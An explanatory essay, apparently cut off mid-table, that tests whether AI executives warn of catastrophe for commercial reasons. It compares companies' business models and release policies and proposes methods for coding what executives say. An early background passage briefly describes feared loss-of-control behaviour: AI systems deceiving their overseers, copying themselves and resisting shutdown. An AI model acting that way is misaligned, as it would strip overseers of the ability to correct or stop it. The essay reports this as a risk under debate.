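# Why some AI companies warn of catastrophe and others dismiss it: testing the hype hypothesis by comparing companies

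## Why AI leaders' warnings are disputed and what comparing companies can add

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagree publicly about whether their technology could cause a catastrophe. Some say it could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. Others, who build or supply much the same technology, call such warnings hysterical or unscientific. The argument is at least ten years old, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026. That month, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down the same month (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

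Such a wide gap is hard to explain by one side knowing something the other does not, since Nvidia's chips power much of the industry whose leaders are worried. So people look for motives, as Huang did when he told CBS that the warners "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know what the reasons were. The hype hypothesis generalizes that suspicion, holding that AI leaders warn of catastrophe mainly because the warnings benefit their companies.

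One way to test the hype hypothesis is to compare companies. If companies warn of catastrophe because it is profitable, the ones that stand to profit should be the ones that warn. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this comparison in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024) and concluded that the hypothesis fails. Whether Lovely was right depends on one premise, which takes some background to explain.

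### What the warnings are about

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers use a training process, rather than writing these numbers by hand, to adjust them over enormous amounts of data until the model performs well, so nobody can simply read the numbers to tell what the model will do in a new situation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that would rival humans in all areas, and superintelligence means one that would far outdo them. Many current models already work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

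The two main fears are misuse and loss of control. Misuse, the simpler one, means that someone with bad intentions uses a capable model to do what they could not have done alone. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) gives the example of criminals creating and spreading a disease that kills most of the world's population. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists the possibilities that such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Both fears grow with what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, because progress could become too fast for anyone to understand the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this process has started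 across the industry, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down.

A catastrophe warning is a public statement that advanced AI could plausibly cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Warnings about lost jobs or fake videos do not count. People who give catastrophe warnings do not always favor caution. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has called AI an existential risk, mostly with misuse in mind, but also wants the United States to race China to AGI, as Lovely pointed out. A dismissal is a public statement that catastrophe is impossible, negligible or not worth worrying about. Silence does not count as dismissal, because an executive who talks only about products may be unworried, or may be worried but keeping quiet on legal advice.

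Companies also differ in what they do with a finished model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, so it can watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. If a model might help someone build a weapon, publishing its weights looks reckless, and rules based on that worry would fall hardest on companies whose business strategy is to publish. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the developers of the most advanced Western models favoured a slowdown, while advocates of open weights were "far less keen".

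The companies that matter most for the comparison are these:

- Anthropic, which Amodei runs, sells access to its Claude models.
- OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok.
- Google owns the AI lab Google DeepMind and earns most of its money from advertising.
- Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, owns Facebook and Instagram and also lives on advertising.
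- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and is a partner of OpenAI.
- Amazon, which Jeff Bezos founded, runs an online shop and a cloud computing business.
- Nvidia designs the chips on which much of the industry trains and runs its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone AI labs, whose main business is building and selling models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are diversified technology companies that build AI but earn most of their money from other businesses. Nvidia fits neither description, since it sells chips to nearly all the companies competing to build AI.

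### The critics' case

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warning that its product might kill everyone can help a company because a frightening product is an impressive one: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". AI is extraordinarily expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people use it in every part of their lives. They will do that only if they believe the technology is very powerful.

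Investors are a more direct audience. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI dangers such as rogue systems and mass destruction. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) treats the essay as "a pitch deck too". On this reading, calling the technology the most consequential in history is both a caution and a reason to invest, and a company that presents itself as the responsible builder gives customers and investors a reason to prefer it. The article also criticizes Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, as too modest for someone who expects such danger within a year or two. The seventeen-day gap is weak evidence on its own, because Anthropic warns and raises money so often that some warning was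 bound to come shortly before a funding round. The argument about the responsible builder is stronger, because it identifies a benefit that Anthropic can get from warnings but a company like Meta can't.

Warnings of extinction may also help AI companies avoid regulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and responded to evidence that cigarettes did harm by asking for more research. AI companies, in this account, respond to evidence of discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes by talking about a much larger harm that has not happened yet. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe, thinks the strategy worked. In September 2023 Ursula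 von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

That sequence fits the theory, but it would fit equally well if von der Leyen believed the letter and separately listened to companies that wanted lighter rules. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of disaster. That observation also counts against the theory, because if telling the public that your product could wipe out civilisation were good for business, it would be strange that no earlier industry did so.

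The critics also disagree about what kind of regulation the warnings are supposed to buy. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the suggestions then in circulation. One was regulatory capture: executives frighten lawmakers into burdensome rules that large companies can afford and small competitors cannot. Another was nearly the reverse. Executives call for rules about some future machine, and so escape rules about copyright, surveillance and pay in the present. Huang has a version of his own, in which the warners are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". A company could pursue more than one of these aims, but they leave different traces. An executive after regulatory capture should support strict laws when a legislature proposes them, and an executive after delay should fight them. (Bristow and colleagues also list recruitment, since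 important-sounding work attracts staff.)

Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* makes an ethical argument against the warnings, which it calls "doom trolling." Newport, a computer scientist, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are spreading anxiety for profit. This leaves out a company that believes its warnings but also believes that stopping alone would make things worse. The Ford comparison doesn't cover that case, because one carmaker's defective truck does not become more dangerous when another carmaker stays in business. Amodei holds this view, or professes to. He wrote that not building the technology means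 forgoing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers. The view is also very convenient for the head of an AI company.

These arguments tend to stall because almost any single statement can be read both ways. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios reported that people widely saw the post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Observers thus disagreed even about whether the post would hurt or help Anthropic.

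### Lovely's argument

Lovely's way around this was to stop interpreting the people who warn and look at the people who could have warned and did not. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If catastrophe warnings serve the AI industry, the leaders of its richest companies should be among the loudest to warn.
2. Most of those leaders do not warn.
3. So the industry's self-interest is a poor explanation of the warnings.

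Lovely supported the first step by showing how much these companies had at stake. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, each worth over a trillion dollars. Those nine had accounted for half of all growth in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and Nvidia alone had gone from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. For the second step, Lovely reviewed the public remarks of the companies' leaders and found that only Musk had said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. The rest mostly dismissed the idea, changed the subject or said nothing.

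As further support, Lovely observed that Altman and Amodei had begun to sound more optimistic as OpenAI and Anthropic grew, which suggested that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation discourage leaders from warning. That pattern did not last. By September 2026, both companies were far larger and looking towards stock market listings, yet both men were asking for a slowdown.

If the first two steps hold, the third follows, or at least becomes much more likely. Anyone can check the second against the record, though a company's silence needs careful interpretation. The first step is the problem because it moves from what serves "the industry" to what serves each company in it. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the companies share the same incentives.

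AI companies may all gain when the industry grows, but they may well not all gain from warnings of catastrophe. A reputation for safety may be worth a great deal to Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, and almost nothing to a company that sells advertising. Zuckerberg apparently saw warnings as bad for his company. Lovely cites a book by the reporter Cade Metz, according to which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because lawmakers might conclude that companies like Facebook would do harm. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips when others build AI faster, so a slowdown would cost it money whether or not AI threatens extinction. One of Lovely's readers suggested in a comment on the article that executives' differing statements might reflect different market strategies. The reader quoted a paper on the politics of open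 AI that used Microsoft as an example. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had lobbied against regulating open-source AI while its partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should not be open, and Microsoft stood to gain from both.

Shared incentives also wouldn't necessarily lead every company to issue warnings. If warnings bring friendly regulation to the whole industry, a rich company could leave the warning to others and still benefit, without associating its own name with "extinction".

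Lovely's evidence counts heavily against the broad version of the hype hypothesis, in which any large company selling AI gains from warning of catastrophe. A niche version holds that only some companies gain, such as those whose brand is safety or whose only product is AI models, and it predicts Lovely's finding that specialist labs warn while the giants decline to join in. But the same pattern would have an innocent explanation if people who already feared AI founded the specialist labs and kept saying what they believed. To separate these two explanations, the rest of the text tests the shared-incentives premise by comparing how the companies make money, whether they publish their models' weights, and what their founders believed before they had anything to sell.

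### Motive and truth

This test cannot show whether the warnings are true. A tobacco executive who says for selfish reasons that a rival's cigarettes cause cancer is still right. Serazio accepts this, writing that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale. Serazio considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". That is a claim about the warnings' effect, and it is weaker than the hype hypothesis, which is about why people make them. Bristow and colleagues likewise report a view among AI ethics researchers that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the concern is valid.

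A leader can also believe a warning and benefit from giving it. The hype hypothesis holds only if the leader would mostly stop warning without that benefit. Comparing companies tests this indirectly, by contrasting leaders who benefit from warning with those who don't.

The answer can change how much weight an executive's word deserves. If the heads of some companies would warn of catastrophe whatever they privately believed, their warnings are evidence of neither danger nor safety, and a listener should rely on the other evidence. Dismissals need the same treatment, since Huang, who gave the 0% estimate, runs a company that profits from rapid AI development. Lovely thought conflicts of interest "alone aren't discrediting", and pointed readers who distrust all the executives to people with special insight and no stake in the outcome, such as Yoshua Bengio. Bengio pioneered methods behind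 modern AI and now warns of extinction, and he has no AI company to promote.

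## Writing down what each explanation predicts

A suspicion about motives is testable only if it predicts which companies will warn of catastrophe and which will not. "They do it for the money" is too vague to predict this, because a warning could make money in several ways, and each would benefit different companies.

### Four ways a warning could pay

The simplest way is advertising, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies voluntarily publish system cards to describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI's card included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and other help that humans had given it, and public figures such as the writer Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story for free. Altman has accused a competitor of something similar. In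 April 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos Preview model only to customers it chose, and it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes Altman comparing this to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million, though he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real.

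If companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, every company that sells capable models should do it, including Google and Microsoft. So should Nvidia, since demand for AI increases demand for its chips. The warnings should also be about models that customers can buy now. Altman's example meets that condition, but a tester should not count it, because it is about software flaws rather than mass death or loss of control.

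Investors matter most to companies that cannot pay for AI out of their own profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have been raising money at historic levels, as The New Republic points out, while the diversified technology companies can fund much of their AI from other earnings. If warnings are meant to persuade investors, we would expect them to come from the stand-alone AI labs, mostly before funding rounds, and to stop once investors need no more persuading. In December 2024, Lovely wrote in Obsolete that if AI companies ever needed doomsday fears to lure investors and engineers, "they definitely don't anymore". If so, the louder warnings of September 2026 need another explanation, although the labs' planned stock market listings gave them a new set of investors to persuade.

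Regulatory capture would benefit a wider group. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, explains it by analogy with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. In Fortune's (2023) account, Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining the country, and bootleggers supported it because they would get rich selling alcohol illegally. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists strict licensing, thresholds based on computing power, and expensive compliance procedures as rules that some AI companies might profit from in a similar way. Depending on their design, such rules could keep out small developers and open-source competitors. If this explanation is right, large developers of closed models should warn of catastrophe and support binding laws, whatever else they sell, while start-ups and companies that publish their weights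 should dismiss the warnings.

People who allege regulatory capture do not all accuse the same companies. The Decoder quotes Andreessen warning of big companies forming a cartel under government protection. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused only Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). If Google and Microsoft turn out not to warn of catastrophe, that would count against Andreessen's claim but not against Sacks's.

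If companies warn of catastrophe to distract from present harms, those with the most present harms to answer for should be the keenest to warn. Meta should be one of them. Kayser-Bril describes litigation in early 2026 in which Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive systems, and their experts replied that the evidence was too weak. But Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative predictions.

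The regulatory capture and distraction explanations therefore make opposite predictions about Meta, which has published its models' weights and also causes plenty of harm already. Someone who can choose between the two explanations afterward can explain whatever Meta does.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts anyone

Distraction is also the mechanism researchers have examined most closely. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

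Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. It starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
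- It leads politicians to legislate about future AI.

The next step in the argument is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The causal steps are poorly supported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction was the reason. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the rush of development then caused the worry. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in theirs while playing risks down, so existing wealth and power are a likelier cause of that prominence than any particular message. As for politicians, California's governor,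 Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues doubted that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a company that wanted to frighten regulators. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that some distraction could happen, especially if a company talks only about systems that do not exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

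The point about causes is persuasive, but some of the evidence is thin. Pichai could hardly have ignored a scandal about his own product. Newsom's veto shows that the warnings failed to produce a law, but they could still have taken up the legislature's time. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so a suspicious reader could ask about motives here too.

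Experiments provide better evidence, at least about ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in the two experiments that measured it on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

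One result leaned toward the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

Legislatures and funders may behave differently from people reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The research suggests that distraction is a poor tactic, which is some reason to doubt that clever people rely on it, but an executive might still try to distract lawmakers and fail.

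### The broad and niche versions

In both versions of the hype hypothesis, leaders warn of catastrophe mainly because their companies gain from the warnings. In the broad version any large company selling AI gains, while in the niche version only companies with a particular feature do. Whoever proposes the niche version has to name that feature, such as a safety brand or having no major product except AI models. Anthropic has both, while OpenAI depends on its models but is not especially known for caution. Advertising belongs to the broad version, and so does regulatory capture as Andreessen describes it, although publishers of open weights are an awkward exception. Fundraising and Sacks's accusation against Anthropic belong to the niche version.

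Three other explanations for why some companies warn and others don't leave room for sincere warnings. Under the business model explanation, the difference depends on where a company's revenue comes from. Perhaps stand-alone AI labs profit from fear, but it could equally be that a company with an advertising or chip business to protect discourages its leaders from saying what they think, while leaders elsewhere speak freely. Under the open-weights explanation, companies dismiss catastrophe when taking it seriously would make their release strategy look reckless. Under the earlier-beliefs explanation, leaders mostly repeat what they thought before they had an AI business to promote.

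| Explanation | Who should warn | Who should dismiss | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad version | Most large companies selling AI, including diversified ones | Almost nobody | Most of these companies dismiss catastrophe or say nothing |
| Niche version | Only companies with the named feature, such as a safety brand | No firm prediction, since the others may just stay silent | Companies without the feature warn as often, or leaders warned just as strongly before they could gain |
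| Business model | Stand-alone AI labs | Diversified technology companies and chipmakers | Leaders of diversified companies warn, or leaders of stand-alone labs dismiss |
| Open weights | Companies that keep their best models closed | Companies that publish their best models' weights | A company changes its release policy and its leaders' message stays the same |
| Earlier beliefs | Companies whose leaders were already on record as worried | Companies whose leaders were already on record as unworried | Leaders change their message when their business interests change |

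Anthropic is a nearly useless test case because every explanation predicts that it will warn. It is a stand-alone lab with closed models, a safety brand and a chief executive who worried about AI before founding it. Companies on which the explanations disagree are much more useful. Yann LeCun was among the Facebook researchers whom Zuckerberg brought to the 2014 meeting with Musk to back him up. Alexander (2026) mentions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If the company counts as a stand-alone lab, the business model explanation predicts that he will warn and the earlier-beliefs explanation predicts that he will dismiss the risk, so the case distinguishes between them, although it is only one small company.

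### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a tester picks nine companies and decides in advance that each would warn with probability 0.7 if the broad version is true and 0.3 if it is false. These numbers are made up. The tester then finds that three of the nine warn.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable this result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Each company that warns multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, in favour of the broad version. Each company that does not warn multiplies it by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. For three that warn and six that don't, that gives:

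(7/3)³ × (3/7)⁶ = (3/7)³ = 27/343 ≈ 0.079

The three companies that warn cancel out three of those that don't, leaving three factors of 3/7. Multiplied together, these make the result about 13 times as probable if the broad version is false. Someone who began by thinking the broad version 80% likely, or 4 to 1 in favour, should end up at about 3 to 1 against.

The strength of this evidence depends on the two probabilities. A defender of the broad version might say that 0.7 is too high because rich companies can let others do the warning and still enjoy the benefits. With 0.5 instead, the evidence against the broad version shrinks to about 1.6 to 1. The 0.3, which is how often leaders would warn if they had nothing to gain, is also debatable, and it can be roughly checked against the views of people outside the companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics,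 in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Answering a survey is easier than warning the public, but if the baseline is 0.5 and the broad version's figure is 0.7 again, the ratio is about 8 to 1 against the broad version.

The multiplication also assumes that the nine companies are independent, but companies that share founders, staff or funders can behave as one. If the six companies that did not warn amounted to only three independent cases, they would cancel out the three that did, leaving no evidence against the broad version.

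The same result is almost no evidence against the niche version. Suppose the tester has named three companies with the relevant feature, and gives each of them a 0.7 chance of warning and each of the other six a 0.3 chance. The probability that exactly three of the nine warn is then 24%, compared with 27% if every company has a 0.3 chance and 2% under the broad version. The result therefore counts only about 1.1 to 1 against the niche version, compared with 13 to 1 against the broad version.

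Testing the niche version requires knowing which companies warned as well as how many. If exactly the three companies with the feature warned, the ratio is (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, in favour of the niche version over an explanation that gives every company a 0.3 probability of warning. But if the founders of those three companies had also feared AI for years before starting them, the earlier-beliefs explanation assigns every company the same probability as the niche version does, and the ratio between the two is 1. Distinguishing them would require a company with only the brand or only the beliefs.

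All this assumes that the tester named the three companies beforehand. There are 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine, so naming the right three in advance would be impressive. A tester who already knows which companies warned can easily find something they have in common.

### A selfish motive for every position

Most attempts to explain the warnings go wrong by reading the statement first and looking for the motive afterwards. Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026) is a good example. This Chinese commentary, whose title means roughly "Five men in one 'AI doomsday' play", appeared on 17 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed. It finds a selfish motive for all three of them, and for two men on the other side:

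- Amodei is preparing to list Anthropic on the stock market, and talk of safety raises the price.
- Altman's OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 and its growth has slowed, so safety is a respectable reason to postpone a listing.
- Musk's xAI is trying to catch up, and a slowdown helps whoever is behind.
- Huang needs spending on AI infrastructure to keep growing exponentially.
- Donald Trump, who called the fears a hoax, wants to stay ahead of China and to defuse voters' anger about data centres before the midterm elections.

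Any of these explanations could be true, but together they could account for almost anything a company said. On these accounts, Amodei warns because a listing is close, and Altman warns because he would like one to be further away. A slowdown suits Anthropic because it is ahead, and xAI because it is behind. If Amodei had said nothing, a writer could have explained that he didn't want to frighten investors just before a listing. A theory that explains a warning, a dismissal and silence equally well gives all three the same probability, so none of them can count for or against it. Huxiu's commentator complains that claims about doomsday cannot be falsified, but the commentary has the same problem.

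A company's optimism doesn't help test the hype hypothesis, because it can be read as hype too. In a 2024 essay on AI's benefits, Amodei explained that he had mostly avoided the subject, partly because AI companies that talk about benefits "can come off like propagandists" or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats that explanation as the start of a piece of hype. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. On regulation, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that alarm about AI can support strict licensing, while *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that it reinforces calls for unregulated progress. If both count as confirmation, a company's position on a new law can't count against the hypothesis either.

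Some of the motives on Huxiu's list imply decent predictions that someone could write down now. If Musk wants a slowdown because xAI is behind, he should lose interest when it takes the lead. If Altman wants an excuse for postponing a listing, his warnings should fade after OpenAI goes public. One fact in the commentary already counts against Musk's supposed motive. He said in 2014, years before he founded xAI, that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

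The remedy is to fix the predictions before reading the companies' statements. For each company, the tester records where its revenue comes from, whether it publishes its weights, how it markets itself and what its founders used to believe. The tester then writes down how likely a warning is under each explanation, dates the document and doesn't change it afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi similarly registered 69 hypotheses in advance and documented every change they made between one experiment and the next, so readers can check whether they added or dropped the distraction hypothesis after seeing the data. For disputes like this, Bristow and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out together which of their assumptions evidence could test. A believer in the hype hypothesis and a doubter could fill in the table of predictions together before either looks anything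 up.

In late 2026 this rule is hard to follow strictly, because anyone interested enough to make the comparison already knows what Amodei and Huang think. A tester can still make honest predictions about companies whose leaders' statements they haven't read, and about what the famous executives will say after a change such as a stock market listing or a decision to stop publishing weights. These new cases matter most for testing the niche version, because its main prediction is the pattern Lovely had already found.

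## Measuring what a company says, with the record from 2023 to 2025

Lovely found that pattern by collecting technology executives' statements and judging them one at a time. Another reader could count the same quotations differently, because executives rarely say outright that AI will or won't kill everyone. A tester therefore needs written rules for classifying remarks, and someone with the opposite suspicion should get the same result by applying them.

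### Four codes for a statement

In this kind of research, coding means sorting statements into fixed categories. Four are enough here:

- Dismisses: the speaker rules catastrophe out or waves it away.
- Silent: the speaker avoids the question, or a search finds nothing from them on the subject.
- Calls the risk manageable: the speaker grants that catastrophe could happen but presents it as unlikely, far off or avoidable with ordinary care.
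- Warns of catastrophe: the speaker gives a catastrophe warning, as defined at the start, and treats the danger as a live problem.

The main difficulty is telling the last two apart, because an executive can think catastrophe is unlikely and still warn about it. In February 2024 Axios reported Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and his view that things would otherwise go "really, really great". This is still a warning, despite the optimism about the other outcome. Coders can ask whether the speaker thinks ordinary care by the companies will be enough to prevent catastrophe.

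Some denials cover only a limited period. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said that nothing Meta or its competitors would be working on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risks. The statement doesn't cover later models, such as those of 2030, so it belongs under "manageable" rather than "dismisses". LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in these years, often accused AI companies of spreading fear to capture regulators. A coder should treat such accusations as opinions about the people who warn, and look for a separate statement about the risk itself.

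It is safer to count how many speakers fall under each of the four codes than to number the codes from one to four and take averages. Averaging would treat silence as a belief halfway between two others, and it could make a company with one executive who warns and one who dismisses look the same as a company whose executives say nothing.

Coders should record the policy a speaker asks for (no new rules, voluntary commitments, binding law, or a slowdown) separately from what the speaker says about the risk, because one does not always predict the other. When *Good Morning America* asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question, so he should be coded as silent on the risk and in favour of rules. Huang dismissed the danger in a *New Yorker* profile that November, but in the same profile he told an audience that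 no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. Schmidt warns of the danger and also wants to race. The regulatory capture explanation predicts a particular combination of warning and policy, which a single score for both would hide.

Forecasts of mass unemployment also need their own code. A claim that AI will soon do most office work is a sales pitch to employers of office workers, and a much more direct one than a claim about extinction. If coders counted both as warnings, every executive who advertised automation would seem to be warning of catastrophe. The only downside Altman specified in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" was disruption to the labour market, so he counts as silent about catastrophe in that essay under these rules.

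### Whose words count, and what silence means

The main code for each company should come from its chief executive's statements, because the chief executive answers for the company and has the most to gain or lose from its reputation. Statements by other senior executives are coded in a second column and official documents in a third. Statements by researchers below that level, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, are not counted, because the company may prefer not to publicise an employee's worries.

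Merging the columns and giving each company the most alarming thing that anyone senior has said would bias the comparison by making big companies look more alarmed. They have more executives, and so a greater chance that one of them is frightened.

Only public statements should count. According to several sources that Lovely cites in Obsolete, Google co-founder Larry Page has privately called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist". If that is accurate, it tells us something about Page, but private remarks cannot be advertising, and the public hears only the ones that someone chose to repeat.

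Silence is only meaningful if somebody searched properly for statements, and a coder should also note whether anyone asked the person about extinction. Cook was asked and avoided the question. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, didn't mention extinction when he wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about the "GenAI revolution" and its benefits, but his letter wasn't answering a question about it. Lovely found no public statement on the subject from Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, or from C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the manufacturer of nearly all advanced AI chips, perhaps only because interviewers ask them about other things.

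### A fixed search and two coders

Without a search rule, a tester will look hardest where they expect to find something. For *Unmitigated?*, an MIT FutureTech study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the same two keyword searches on every company's website and kept up to 80 results for each. They had tuned the keywords on known relevant documents from ten companies. They also emailed the companies to ask them to point out anything missing, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

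Executives can be compared in the same way, using a fixed list of search terms ("extinction", "existential risk", "lose control", "superintelligence"), a fixed range of dates, and the same number of interviews, speeches and published letters for each person. The equal number matters because Musk, for example, gives so many interviews and posts so often that he would probably have said something alarming even if he were no more worried than Cook.

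Two people should then code every statement without seeing each other's answers, ideally with the speaker's name and company removed. (This won't disguise Musk.) They should report how far they agreed, but a plain percentage can mislead, because two coders who both write "no warning" almost every time will agree almost every time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

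κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues had two people label sentences from American company filings. For risks to a company's reputation, the labels matched 95.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.75. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement, because few sentences concerned reputation. For competitive risks, the labels matched 82% of the time and kappa was 0.60. Catastrophe warnings are also rare in most companies' statements, so the raw agreement rate will overstate how reliably people can label them.

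Language models can do a first pass of labelling passages. In Saeri and colleagues' study, a model and a human agreed on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk with a kappa between 0.64 and 0.88, depending on the human, while the kappa for pairs of humans was between 0.43 and 0.72. Models are less dependable on rare categories. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a model to label British annual reports and checked it against 474 passages that a person had labelled. The model marked 40 of those passages as describing actual harm from AI, and it was wrong every time. Jaworski and Sutton then reviewed every such label in the full collection by hand, and a tester should do the same with every apparent catastrophe warning. They had only one human annotator, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed with the first.

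### Twelve executives, 2023 to 2025

The table rates twelve people on the scale. Lovely gathered most of the quotations. Where someone gave more than one answer, the rating is based on their reply to the most direct question about catastrophe.

| Speaker | Position at the time | Code | Deciding statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Warns | Put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% |
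| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Warns | Signed the extinction statement of May 2023 |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Warns | Signed the same statement |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, xAI | Warns | Told a conference in March 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of ending humanity |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | Manageable, close to warning | Told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk was high but that he had faith in humanity to meet it |
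| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Manageable | Said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be a real problem, to be avoided by keeping humans in charge |
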